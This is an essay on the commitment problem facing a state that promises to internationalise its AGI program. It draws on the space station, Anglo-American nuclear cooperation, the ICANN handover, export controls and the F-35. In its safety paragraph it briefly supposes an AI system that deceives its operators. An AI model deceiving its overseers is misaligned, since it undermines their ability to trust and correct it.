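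Any country can withdraw with a year's notice. Because Canada's robotic arm is essential for building and maintaining the station, Canada agreed that if it leaves, it will make sure the United States can keep using the arm, and will hand over drawings, software and spare parts on request. The United States would have to compensate Canada for any equipment it transferred. Russia's contribution is at least as essential, but Russia made no such promise. If it gave notice, the partners would only have to "endeavour" to agree on terms.

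The first crew moved into the space station about five months before the station agreement took effect between the United States and Russia in March 2001. The agreement took effect for the European countries only in June 2005, according to the Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

### Why neither side could leave

The American and Russian halves of the station cannot easily operate alone. The American half supplies much of the electricity, and its gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way without using fuel. Russian engines raise the orbit, which would otherwise decay because of drag from the thin upper atmosphere. For many years only Russia's Soyuz spacecraft could serve as a lifeboat.

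The value of having two countries' spacecraft became obvious in February 2003, when the Shuttle Columbia broke up, killing its crew. NASA grounded the remaining Shuttles, and Soyuz carried crews to and from the station instead. The partners cut the station's crew from three to two to save supplies. Food ran so short in late 2004 that the astronauts would have had to come home if a Russian cargo ship had failed to dock that December.

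Dependence on Russia weakened the American nonproliferation policy that the partnership was supposed to support. In 2000 Congress restricted NASA's station payments to Russia unless the president certified that Russia was preventing the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to Iran. No president did so. But Russia's obligation to carry American astronauts for free was about to run out, and in November 2005 Congress changed the law to let NASA pay Russia until 2012, an exemption it later extended.

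NASA retired the Shuttle in July 2011, and for almost nine years only Russia's Soyuz spacecraft carried people to the station. The price of a seat rose from roughly $20 million in the mid-2000s to more than $80 million. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for space, suggested that the Americans get there by trampoline. Russia threatened to leave the station after 2020, but agreed the next year to stay until about 2024. NASA stopped depending on Russia for transport in May 2020, when the American company SpaceX flew its first crew to the station.

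Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, asked who would prevent the station from falling on the United States or Europe if sanctions ended cooperation. His successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. Yet in July the two agencies agreed to exchange seats, and that autumn an American flew on a Soyuz and a Russian on a SpaceX capsule. With the exchange, at least one American and one Russian would be on board to run their countries' systems even if one type of spacecraft could not fly.

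Europe ended its joint Mars rover mission with Russia in the same year. Ending it was expensive but endangered no one, because the rover was still on Earth. The station partnership continued, which suggests that dependence held it together more than goodwill did.

No partner had withdrawn by 2026. Russia agreed in 2023 to stay until 2028, and the other partners have committed to 2030. NASA has hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that will bring the station down after that. American cargo ships have raised the station's orbit, so the United States needs Russia less than it did in 2014. Russia plans to build its own station.

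### China built its own

China never became a partner, although its officials expressed interest in joining during the 2000s. In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from using its funds for bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies without specific permission. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman behind the measure, was worried about espionage and human rights. Congress has kept the restriction in later spending laws but exempts activities that meet certain security and human rights conditions.

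The restriction applies to bilateral work, but the 1998 agreement already required all the partners to agree before an outsider could use a laboratory on the station. The United States could therefore have blocked Chinese experiments even in a European or Japanese module.

China launched the first module of its Tiangong station in April 2021 and completed the basic three-module structure in late 2022. The station normally holds three people and is much smaller than the ISS. The 2011 law cannot have caused the project, because China's human spaceflight plan had included a space station since 1992. Being excluded from the ISS left China with one less alternative to building alone, and may have made the project easier to justify at home.

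The partnership with Russia did not prevent Russian technology from reaching China either. One of Logsdon and Millar's participants described China's Shenzhou crew capsule as clearly an upgrade of Soyuz. China has accepted other countries' experiments for its own station, Tiangong, and in 2025 it agreed to train Pakistani astronauts. If the ISS closes on schedule and nothing replaces it, countries that want to send someone to a government-run station may have to ask China.

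### Would a rival join an AGI program this way?

Russia's entry gives some support to Aschenbrenner's belief that a defeated rival will accept a junior place. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia needed money, and Yeltsin wanted good relations with Washington. But Russia was still ahead of the United States in building space stations, and it received cash, ownership and a degree of equality because NASA urgently needed that ability.

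China's position in AI looks more like its position in space than like Russia's in 1993. It can pay for its own program, and by Finke's estimate its best models are only about seven months behind American ones. China would face the choice Russia did only if the American lead became much larger or China became much weaker.

The stakes were also lower than they would be with AGI. A country that left the station would lose money, prestige and research, but its rivals would not gain the power to defeat it. The United States could accept relying on Russian engines because a failure would endanger only a few astronauts and an expensive laboratory. Neither government would as readily rely on the other for a system essential to its national defense.

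AGI would also be harder to divide into parts that partners could own separately. Russia could keep Zvezda because it was a physical module that the rest of the station needed, and the United States depended on Soyuz for almost nine years after retiring the Shuttle. Whoever holds the complete model weights has the whole system. Partners could still supply chips and electricity or share control of the data centers, but the leading state might replace their contributions quickly, perhaps with the help of AGI.

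A government could copy the station's arrangement more closely by letting partners build essential parts of the program before AGI exists. It would then have to accept the delays and security risks that supporters of a national program want to avoid by building alone.

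## Why might leaders delay or break the promise?

The International Space Station partnership survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine partly because neither Russia nor its partners could run the station alone. A state that built AGI by itself would have no such dependence on other countries to make it keep its promise to share ownership. Its leaders could make the promise in good faith, then find that they would lose more by keeping it than by breaking it. They could also postpone sharing every year without ever refusing to share.

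### The commitment problem

In a commitment problem, a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. The standard account is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments in a dispute should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one because they bluff about their strength or determination. Even when neither side is bluffing, they can fail because no higher authority can make them keep an agreement.

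This matters most when one state is about to become much stronger. It would like to promise its rival that it won't use its new strength to demand more. Once it is stronger, though, it can demand more, and the rival will have to give way because it would be less likely to win a war. Both governments can see this coming, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

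This problem can arise without greed or dishonesty. In Fearon's account, the states understand each other's motives perfectly, and the weaker one fears the peace it will have to accept, not an attack. His example is Russia before the First World War, whose growing power alarmed Germany and Austria. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A leading state with AGI would face the same difficulty even if everyone believed its leaders were decent.

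Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be for a rival to prefer fighting now. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently reduce it to 80. The rival has a 70 percent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 56 a year to it on average. If the leader's AGI program then cuts that chance to 40 percent, the leader could expect 48 a year from a war and would accept no less in a settlement. The rival could keep at most 52, so a patient rival would rather fight now. If its chance fell only to 50 percent, it could keep 60 and would do better to wait.

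If states are patient, a rival does better by fighting early when waiting would lower its chance of winning by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of what is at stake that war would destroy. In the example, this threshold is 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to make fighting early worthwhile, so nuclear weapons might make a rival wait. But a rival that waits because war is too destructive still has no reason to believe the promise.

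The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size, because governments can adjust to a slow change by renegotiating as they go. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and considers commitment problems the more important of his two causes of war. For the same reason, Justen worries that other governments would refuse deals with a leader that could break them with few consequences.

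Fearon does point out that the stronger state can avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. European powers did something similar when one of them gained territory and let the others make "compensating" gains. However, this works by changing the balance of power before the rival decides whether to fight, and a promise to change it in ten years does not affect the balance today.

### How patient would the leader have to be?

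Governments keep many promises that nobody can enforce because they would be worse off in the long run if they broke them. Whether the same would hold for a promise to open AGI to international ownership depends on what the leader could gain by breaking it, what its partners could do in response, and how much the leader cares about the future.

In an invented example, a shared project earns 100 in each period and pays the leader 52, the share MacAskill proposes for the United States. The leader could instead seize the full 100 once. Its partners would then withhold chips, close their markets and restart their own programs, leaving the leader with 40 in every later period. Breaking the promise would therefore gain the leader 48 once and lose it 12 in each period after that.

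Let *δ* be the value the leader places today on receiving 1 in the next period. If *δ* is 0.9, for example, 100 next period is worth 90 now. Sharing forever is worth 52/(1 − *δ*), and breaking the promise is worth 100 + 40*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*), sharing is at least as good when

52 ≥ 100(1 − *δ*) + 40*δ*,

which simplifies to 60*δ* ≥ 48, or *δ* ≥ 0.8. The promise holds if the leader values the next period at 0.8 or more of the present one.

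If a period is a year, keeping the promise doesn't seem to require much patience from a government, but politicians may have shorter time horizons than their countries. Suppose a president values next year at 0.95 of this one, but also sees a 20 percent chance each year of losing office and no longer caring about the outcome. The president then effectively values next year at 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, of this one, which is too low to make keeping the promise worthwhile.

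Suppose now that AGI lets the leader replace its partners' chips and defeat any rival program, so that breaking the promise gives it lasting dominance worth 80 in each period. By the same calculation, the leader would keep the promise only if *δ* were at least 2.4. Even a leader that valued the next period's gains as much as this period's would have a *δ* of only 1, so no degree of patience is enough.

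| Leader's income in each later period after breaking the promise | Value it must place on the next period to keep the promise |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.96 |
| 52 or more | No value is high enough |

The partners' ability to hurt the leader after a broken promise matters more than the leader's patience. Fearon makes a related point with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't make them cooperate, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. A country that had lost its AI industry and its nuclear deterrent would be in a similar position.

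Delay is also harder to punish than an open breach. Withholding chips or closing markets would hurt the partners too, so they might not do it over a one-year delay. The leader could then delay again the next year.

### Have powerful states ever bound themselves?

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) makes the best historical case for optimism. Ikenberry argues that a state that wins a major war can dominate the others, abandon them, or build an order they willingly accept. The United States took the third course after the Second World War. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and several alliances in Asia. These institutions gave other countries a voice and set some limits on American power. In return, those countries committed themselves to an arrangement that suited the United States and could outlast the peak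 of its power.

Ikenberry thinks two conditions make strong and weak states more likely to agree on limits to the strong state's power. One is a large gap in power, because a very strong state can more easily give up short-term gains, and weaker states are eager for protection against being dominated or abandoned. The other is democracy, because outsiders can see how a democracy makes its decisions and can lobby it, which makes its commitments more believable.

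Ikenberry tests this on three settlements. In 1815 Britain tried to bind the European powers together, but most were not democracies, and a general security guarantee failed partly because of Tsar Alexander of Russia's erratic personal diplomacy. In 1919 several of the victors were democracies and an agreement was within reach, but Ikenberry blames its failure on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. Conditions were best in 1945, when the gap in power was also widest.

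A state that alone had AGI would easily meet the first condition, but its lead might be so large that it wouldn't expect to lose it. In 1945 American leaders had reason to expect Europe and Japan to recover, so it made sense to settle the rules while the United States was strongest. As with Intelsat, that reason disappears if the leader expects its dominance to grow.

The second condition holds for the United States and most of its allies, but not for China, whether China is the leader or a partner. The condition also depends on outsiders being able to see what the leader is doing. A secret national program would give up much of the openness that made American promises credible.

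The leading states Ikenberry studied also gave up less than an AGI leader would. He concedes that the United States tried to bind other countries while keeping itself as free as possible, and it never put its army or nuclear weapons under their control. A country that internationalized its AGI program would have to hand over the source of its power as well as accept rules about its use.

The political scientist Charles Glaser (2019) rejects much of the argument. He agrees that breaking commitments can damage a state's reputation, but thinks the benefits of breaking them may be far larger when the stakes are high enough. That is when weaker states most need the commitment to hold. He points out that when Britain and France worried about a revived West Germany, they did not trust a purely European institution to restrain it and wanted American power in Europe as well.

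Allies might still accept an AGI deal that they did not consider binding. Glaser explains that weak states join alliances even when these cannot protect them from the strongest member, either because their other options are worse or because they believe that member has little interest in harming them. Western Europe allied with the United States for both reasons.

Whether institutions can also reassure rivals is a harder question. Ikenberry argues that Western institutions reassured Soviet leaders, who accepted a united Germany in NATO with little resistance partly because they thought the West was less likely to exploit them. Glaser answers that these institutions mainly governed relations among their members, and that the theory explains little about countries outside them. If Ikenberry is right, a well-run arrangement among allies could make a rival less afraid of AGI. But the Soviet Union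 still had thousands of nuclear weapons when it took that risk, so it was not relying only on Western restraint.

### Britain's promised share of the bomb

The United States has previously promised a partner a continuing role in a decisive technology and then withdrawn it. Britain had started atomic research early, and in August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec to pool "all available British and American brains and resources" (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). The agreement restricted how the two countries could use the bomb and required both to consent before either shared atomic information with anyone else. But Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

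In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and extended the promise. The U.S. State Department's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944) records that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so Britain now had a written promise that the United States could not end alone.

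The wartime agreements between Roosevelt and Churchill were weak because hardly anyone knew about them. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and British voters removed Churchill in July. The Hyde Park agreement remained obscure within the American government, according to the UK Defence Journal. The Americans mislaid their copy, and Churchill had to have the British one photographed and flown out by a trusted officer. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943) lists the Quebec Agreement as a treaty in force from the day the leaders signed it, but the US Senate never voted on it.

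Truman signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation" with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada in November 1945. The following April he told Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, that this did not oblige the United States to help Britain design and build atomic plants. American officials also argued against helping because it would undermine the United Nations talks on international control.

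Congress then made cooperation illegal. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill originally allowed some international exchange of scientific information. While Congress was debating it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and British police arrested the physicist Alan Nunn May. By the time Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, it restricted civilian as well as military data. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that the law would have been different if he had known about the Quebec Agreement.

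When senators learned of the agreement, they objected that Britain had a veto over the American bomb. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto in return for a limited exchange of information. Talks about a closer partnership collapsed in 1950, after Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying.

Britain had meanwhile decided to build its own bomb. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and American leaders became more eager to combine their allies' scientific efforts with their own. Eisenhower thought the 1946 act had been a mistake, and according to Baylis, many American scientists, officials and politicians worked with the British to change it. Congress amended the law in the summer of 1958, and the two governments signed a new agreement that allowed them to exchange weapon designs.

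The amended law allowed this only with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, and only Britain qualified. Britain regained its place as a partner after spending twelve years and a great deal of money showing that it could manage without the partnership. An ally that had given up its own AI program in return for a share of someone else's could not regain its place this way.

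Friendship between the two governments did have some effect. Their air forces kept close ties throughout, and Ball (2009), in *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain*, argues that historians cannot understand the period's nuclear diplomacy without considering those ties. But the United States took twelve years to restore a promise to its closest ally, so a rival could reasonably expect to wait longer.

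### Who else could hold it up?

The United States broke its promise of nuclear cooperation with Britain without anyone in Washington needing to plan it. New leaders, a Congress that didn't know what the president had signed, and a spy scandal were enough. An AGI program would probably face the same obstacles and several new ones.

A later government might not keep the promise. A transfer lasting ten years would span at least three American presidential terms. Presidents can abandon their predecessors' agreements, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and they have withdrawn from ratified treaties without asking the Senate. Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the reasons commitments fail, along with the lack of any authority above states.

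**Legislatures may block the transfer.** A US treaty needs the support of 67 senators if all 100 vote, and an AGI treaty would also need laws to move money and property. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which kept the United States out of the League of Nations. Even the postwar order that Ikenberry admires lost a major part in 1950, when Truman stopped seeking Congress's approval for the International Trade Organization.

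Security agencies would advise on whether it was safe to proceed to the next step. Their officials would have reason to favor delay, because they would be blamed if a transfer they approved led to stolen weights, but not if a foreign country missed out on dividends. The agencies would also hold most of the secret evidence on whether rivals were cheating, so partners would struggle to challenge their advice.

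If the government had to buy the promised shares from private owners, AGI would make them far more expensive. For example, 48 percent of OpenAI would have cost about $409 billion at its March 2026 valuation. If AGI made the company worth ten times as much, the same stake would cost about $4.1 trillion, more than half of what the federal government spends in a year. The government could fix a price in advance, but shareholders would then have a strong reason to fight the deal later.

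**Fear of rivals.** A leader can cite its rivals as a reason to delay, no matter how they are doing. If they are catching up, sharing seems too dangerous, and if they are falling behind, it seems unnecessary.

**Disputes over whether AGI has arrived.** The leader would run most of the tests, and could keep deciding that its system still fell short on some task. Microsoft and OpenAI faced a similar commercial problem, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. States might find it harder to agree on the experts, especially if the panel needed access to classified systems.

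**Safety.** Some delays would be justified. A leader might discover that its system deceives its operators, or that a partner's data center is easy to break into. Outsiders would struggle to tell an honest delay from an excuse. Partners would have good reason to be suspicious if the leader judged the system too dangerous to share but kept running it for its own army and companies. Even then the leader might be honest, since some systems might be safe with one operator but not with another.

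Several of these problems could arise together, and each makes the others harder to detect. Remedies such as fixed dates or independent judges would need to deal with both the leader's temptation to delay or break the promise and others in the country who can cause delay.

### Sixteen years late with the internet's address book

The United States did eventually keep one promise of this kind, to give up its control of the internet's address system. Computers find websites using a master list, the root zone, which shows where to look up each ending, such as .com or .uk. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority's (IANA's) functions include keeping this list and handing out blocks of numerical addresses. American researchers had developed the system with government money, and the US Commerce Department had the final say over changes to the list.

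In June 1998 the department announced that it would hand the system over to a new private nonprofit organization. The department hoped to finish before 2000 and set 30 September 2000 as the latest date, if the organization was stable by then. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), based in California, took on the work that autumn. The department continued to supervise it and to approve changes to the root zone.

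The department missed that date. It gave ICANN a list of tasks to complete first, such as becoming more accountable, and repeatedly extended its supervision when it judged that they weren't finished. Some of its concerns were reasonable, since ICANN was new and had many critics. But in mid-2005 the George W. Bush administration announced that the United States would keep its role in authorizing changes to the root zone, with no end date, instead of giving it up once ICANN finished the tasks.

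Other governments noticed, and at a United Nations summit in Tunis that November, several wanted an international body to take over. They settled for a forum where governments, companies and others could discuss the issue. The same year, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites, after American conservative groups complained. The intervention was small, but it showed other countries how Washington could use its position for domestic reasons.

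The change came after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. That October the heads of ICANN and other technical organizations called for faster progress towards a global arrangement. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, as long as the replacement kept the system secure and open and was not run by governments.

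Engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments spent two years designing the new arrangement. In Congress, opponents led by Senator Ted Cruz argued that it would help authoritarian governments censor the internet. Lawmakers barred the department from spending money to complete the handover, and it had to extend ICANN's contract for another year. In late September 2016 four states sued to stop the transfer. On 30 September a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired that night, sixteen years after the original deadline.

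The department kept its promise, but other states received much less than they would under an internationalized AGI program. Control passed to ICANN, which remains subject to California law. ICANN's users gained new powers, including the ability to remove its directors. Governments mainly advise, so the United States never had to trust a rival with a vote.

The United States also gave up very little. By 2016 its remaining role was mostly to check and approve changes that others had prepared, and ICANN had been doing the daily work for 18 years. Keeping the role had become a liability, because governments that wanted tighter control of the internet could use it as an argument against the existing system. The gain from breaking the promise was small and the harm was growing, the conditions under which a promise holds in the patience example. An AGI leader would have far more to lose by keeping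 its promise, and might not face similar pressure unless other countries could still build a system of their own.

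## What would have to change hands?

The United States handed over its internet role by letting a contract expire. But an international owner of an AGI program would need everything that makes the program work, from the model weights to the electricity supply, and authority over the people who run it. Nobody has transferred such a program, so the list below is inferred from how AI companies and defense projects work today.

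### The inventory

| What the new owner needs | What stands in the way | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Secrecy and export rules; the seller can keep a copy | Legal permission in advance, and joint custody |
| Training code and methods | Engineers keep much of the know-how in their heads | Written records, and a training run that both sides carry out together |
| Data | Copyright licenses and privacy law may forbid passing it on | Transfer rights in every data license from the start |
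| Chips and data centers | Cloud companies and landlords own many of them | Purchase, or leases that allow a change of tenant |
| Power contracts | The utility must accept the new customer | A separate company that holds the contracts, which the new owner can buy |
| Staff | Anyone can resign | Retention pay, and partner-country engineers on the team years earlier |
| Safety tests | The leading state may classify the worst results | Partners' own tests, which the developers have not seen |
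| Security systems | They depend on the host country's intelligence agencies | A security service that several members staff together |
| Companies' intellectual property | It belongs to shareholders | Purchase, or a permanent license that the founding contracts include |
| Legal power to command | Domestic law gives it to a president or a company board | A statute or treaty that makes the owner's orders binding |

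An owner needs the weights, chips, electricity and some skilled operators to run an existing system. Building the next one also requires the training code, the data, the researchers and many more chips. A leading state could hand over only what is needed to run its current system, and the new owner's system might then be out of date within months.

The model's weights are the easiest item to transfer. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The electricity supply is among the hardest to transfer. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses. An international body could not quickly get a new supply of that size, so it would have to take over the program's existing contracts.

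Companies may keep rights over the technology even if the government paid for some of it. Under the Pentagon's standard contract terms, technical data that a firm develops with a mix of public and private money usually comes with "government purpose rights". These let the government pass the data to an international organization, but not for commercial use. An international AGI project on those terms could serve its member governments but might not be able to sell services to customers such as hospitals, and its dividends would come from those sales. The restriction normally ends after five years. The government gets narrower rights over anything a firm develops entirely at its own expense, including most of today's leading models.

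A national program could not hand over its staff the way it could hand over buildings. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the company took Altman back within five days. The engineers of an AGI program could put similar pressure on foreign owners they disliked. Partner countries could protect themselves by placing their own engineers on the program well before the handover, but a national program would exclude foreign engineers to prevent spying.

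The new owner would also need protection from spies. When Belfield wrote his paper, no AI company met even the third of the research organization RAND's five security levels, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees. He expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top levels. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible to keep well-resourced states from stealing model weights without government assistance. An international body has no intelligence agency of its own. If American agencies guarded the project, they would need to examine its systems closely, and the US government would learn things about it that the other owners did not know.

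### Secret from the first day

AI companies protect their methods as trade secrets, which they can sell, whereas a national program would produce state secrets. American officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, which would immediately include the work of a program under government direction.

Some American secrets are marked NOFORN, meaning "not releasable to foreign nationals". Others carry a list of countries that may see them, often Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. An official needs approval to share classified military information beyond its marking, and the agency that produced it usually has a say. A program that marked everything NOFORN for ten years would leave reviewers with a large backlog. Its managers could avoid much of this by writing technical documents for release to named partners from the start and keeping the few secrets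 that must stay American separate.

If the government trained a model on intelligence reports, the weights could become secret too, because a foreign owner might be able to extract parts of the reports from them. The program would have to keep a version trained without classified data, or train a new one before the transfer.

People also need permission to see the documents. The United States gives full security clearances only to its own citizens. Foreigners can work with American secrets if their own government has cleared them and the two governments have agreed to accept each other's checks. The Manhattan Project relied on British assurances about the scientists Britain sent, including Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

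A president can change most classification rules by executive order, but Congress sets the rules for atomic secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private researcher with no government funding. The president can share it with another country only in the ways Congress has allowed, and from 1946 to 1958 those rules excluded even Britain from weapons work. Congress might well apply similar rules to AGI if it came to see the technology as a weapon. Such a law could make a later transfer to an international owner illegal, even if the president had promised it. To prevent this, Congress could name an international owner as a lawful recipient in the same act that imposed the secrecy.

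A transfer would need lawmakers' approval for other reasons too. The Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property, so a president alone could not give away government data centers. A treaty might be enough, since in 1978 a federal appeals court let the transfer of the Panama Canal go ahead under a treaty that only the Senate had approved. Authority over the program would also need a legal basis. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an American board of technical experts with binding power over decisions such as training new models, and thinks Congress would have to grant that power. A board answering to foreign governments would need at least as clear a law, because the program's American director would have to know whose orders to follow if the president disagreed with the owners.

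### AUKUS and the export rules

Export controls can block a transfer even if nothing is classified. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover items on a list of military technology, related technical data, and "defense services", which means helping foreigners make or use those items. The regulations treat an international organization as a foreign person, so giving it technical data counts as an export even if the files stay on a server in the United States.

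American engineers who worked for the new owner might also need permission to use their own skills. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) confirms that the department controls the use of American know-how even when no one transfers technical data. A purely civilian AGI might instead come under the Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

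AUKUS shows how long it can take to relax these rules for close allies. Australia, Britain and the United States announced the partnership on 15 September 2021, mainly to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. American companies generally needed a license to send military technology to either ally. Treaties that the United States signed with each country in 2007 had created some exemptions, but companies made little use of them.

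Congress ordered a broader exemption in the defense act it passed in December 2023, on condition that Britain and Australia had export controls comparable to the American ones and would exempt American firms in return. The State Department certified on 15 August 2024 that both countries met these conditions, according to Mondaq's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense and Sensitive Technology Trade with Australia*. The Commerce Department had already eased its own licensing requirements in April, according to Wiggin and Dana's *AUKUS Milestone Export License Requirements for Australia and the U.K. Significantly Eased* (2024). The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) put the arms exemption into effect on 1 September, nearly three years after the announcement.

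Most of that time passed before Congress acted, and export law did not cause some of the delay, since the three governments did not settle their submarine plan until March 2023. Once the new law passed, the exemption took a little over eight months. A government that passed the necessary law early might therefore avoid much of the delay.

The exemption is still incomplete. By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organizations had qualified to use it. But the State Department checked three months of license requests against its list of excluded technology and found that about 18 percent still needed a license. Those licenses took 16.6 days on average, so the delay was modest. The list's contents are more revealing, because they include design methods and engineering analysis for crewed submarines. One commenter objected that this entry would disrupt the partnership's work,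 but the department kept it, saying it needed to continue reviewing such transfers to protect critical technologies.

American conditions also still apply after the technology leaves the United States. If a British company makes a product from American data that it received under the exemption, it needs American permission to send the product to a country outside AUKUS. An AGI project that adopted this rule could give Germany the weights, let German engineers adapt them for hospitals, and still forbid Germany to pass the adapted weights to Brazil.

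Some commenters asked the department to extend the exemption to Canada, which has a separate, older one, but it replied that the law creating the new exemption did not include Canada. Of the eight allies that MacAskill wants as founders of an AGI project, only Britain and Australia have the AUKUS exemption, and five have no comparable country-wide exemption. AUKUS lets companies trade technology but does not give any country a vote over another's program, so it is an easier case than internationalization.

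### A body that can own it

To own a data center, an international body needs legal personality, which is the ability to hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. An agreement between governments does not automatically create a body with that status. Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's proposal, lacked it for its first nine years. Its members owned the satellites jointly, and Comsat, an American company, managed the system for them. Intelsat became a legal person in 1973 under its permanent agreements.

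The body would also need immunities, so that a court could not seize its computers and a regulator could not demand its weights. Under a 1945 law, the president can grant immunities to an international organization that the United States has joined, but can also withdraw them by executive order. In 2019 the Supreme Court decided that organizations under this law have only the same immunity as foreign governments, so people can sue them over commercial activities. An AGI project that sold its services worldwide would have many such activities. A treaty could give it stronger protection, but people harmed by its systems would then need another way to seek compensation, perhaps a tribunal that the treaty created.

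For security clearances, the project could copy NATO, where each member vets its own citizens under common rules and the others accept the result. But one careless member would put everyone's secrets at risk. The project could instead employ its own investigators, but members would have to open police and intelligence files to them. I doubt that China and the United States would accept either arrangement with each other.

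Finally, the project would need an agreement with the country that hosts its data centers. The United Nations has had one with the United States since 1947. American officials may not enter the headquarters without the secretary-general's consent, and they must use their powers to see that it gets services such as electricity and water on fair terms. The agreement has mostly worked, but in 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the General Assembly, and the Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. An AGI project could not move its data centers abroad if the host refused to admit its foreign inspectors.

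### What the F-35's partners bought

The F-35 fighter program shows how little control a partner may get in return for its money. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes the terms for the eight countries that helped pay for development. The United States was paying 86.3 percent of the cost. Britain, the only top-tier partner, contributed just over $2 billion, or 6.2 percent. It received ten positions in the program office and took part in setting the aircraft's requirements and choosing the main contractor.

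Italy and the Netherlands formed the second tier. Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada formed the third. Each of these five contributed about half a percent or less, and had one employee in the office and no direct vote on requirements. All partners could see most unclassified program documents, but some information was for Americans only.

Export rules applied inside the partnership too. Companies needed more than 400 export authorizations and amendments in the program's first phase, and officials expected over 1,000 in the next. The State Department had created a fast route meant to take five days, but GAO reported in 2006 that companies had made only limited use of it.

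The partners carried little risk in return for their limited role. The estimated cost of the main development phase rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion, and the partners did not have to pay any of the increase. An AGI partner might accept a similar bargain if it mainly wanted the product.

The United States also kept the software. In 2006 the American and British governments reportedly agreed on sharing the program's technology, but Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* quotes a 2009 Reuters interview in which an American official said no partner would receive the aircraft's source code. The United States planned to develop the software at its own facility and send out upgrades. *Access denied?* (Hunt, 2025) reports that even the leading partners still lack full access to the code.

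The jets also rely on data files that help them tell friendly signals from hostile ones. According to Defense-Aerospace's *US Software Stranglehold Threatens F-35 Foreign Operations*, the partners pay for the laboratories that program these files, but the laboratories are in the United States and the code stays under American control. The article is strongly critical of the program, so its account may be one-sided, but it fits what the American official told Reuters. Nineteen governments had still agreed to buy the aircraft by December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024).

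### Turkey's removal

Turkey joined the F-35 development program in 2002 with a commitment of $175 million, and planned to buy 100 aircraft. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defense system. The Pentagon feared that operating the two together would let Russia learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey disputed this, and no neutral body existed to decide who was right. Turkey proposed a joint technical group to study the question, but Washington refused, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*.

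The first parts of Turkey's Russian S-400 air-defense system arrived on 12 July 2019. Five days later the White House announced that Turkey could no longer take part in the F-35 program and would not receive the aircraft it had ordered (AIN, *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program*, 2019). Turkey had formally received its first F-35 at a ceremony in Texas a year earlier, but that jet had stayed in the United States for pilot training. Six aircraft built for Turkey remain in storage there.

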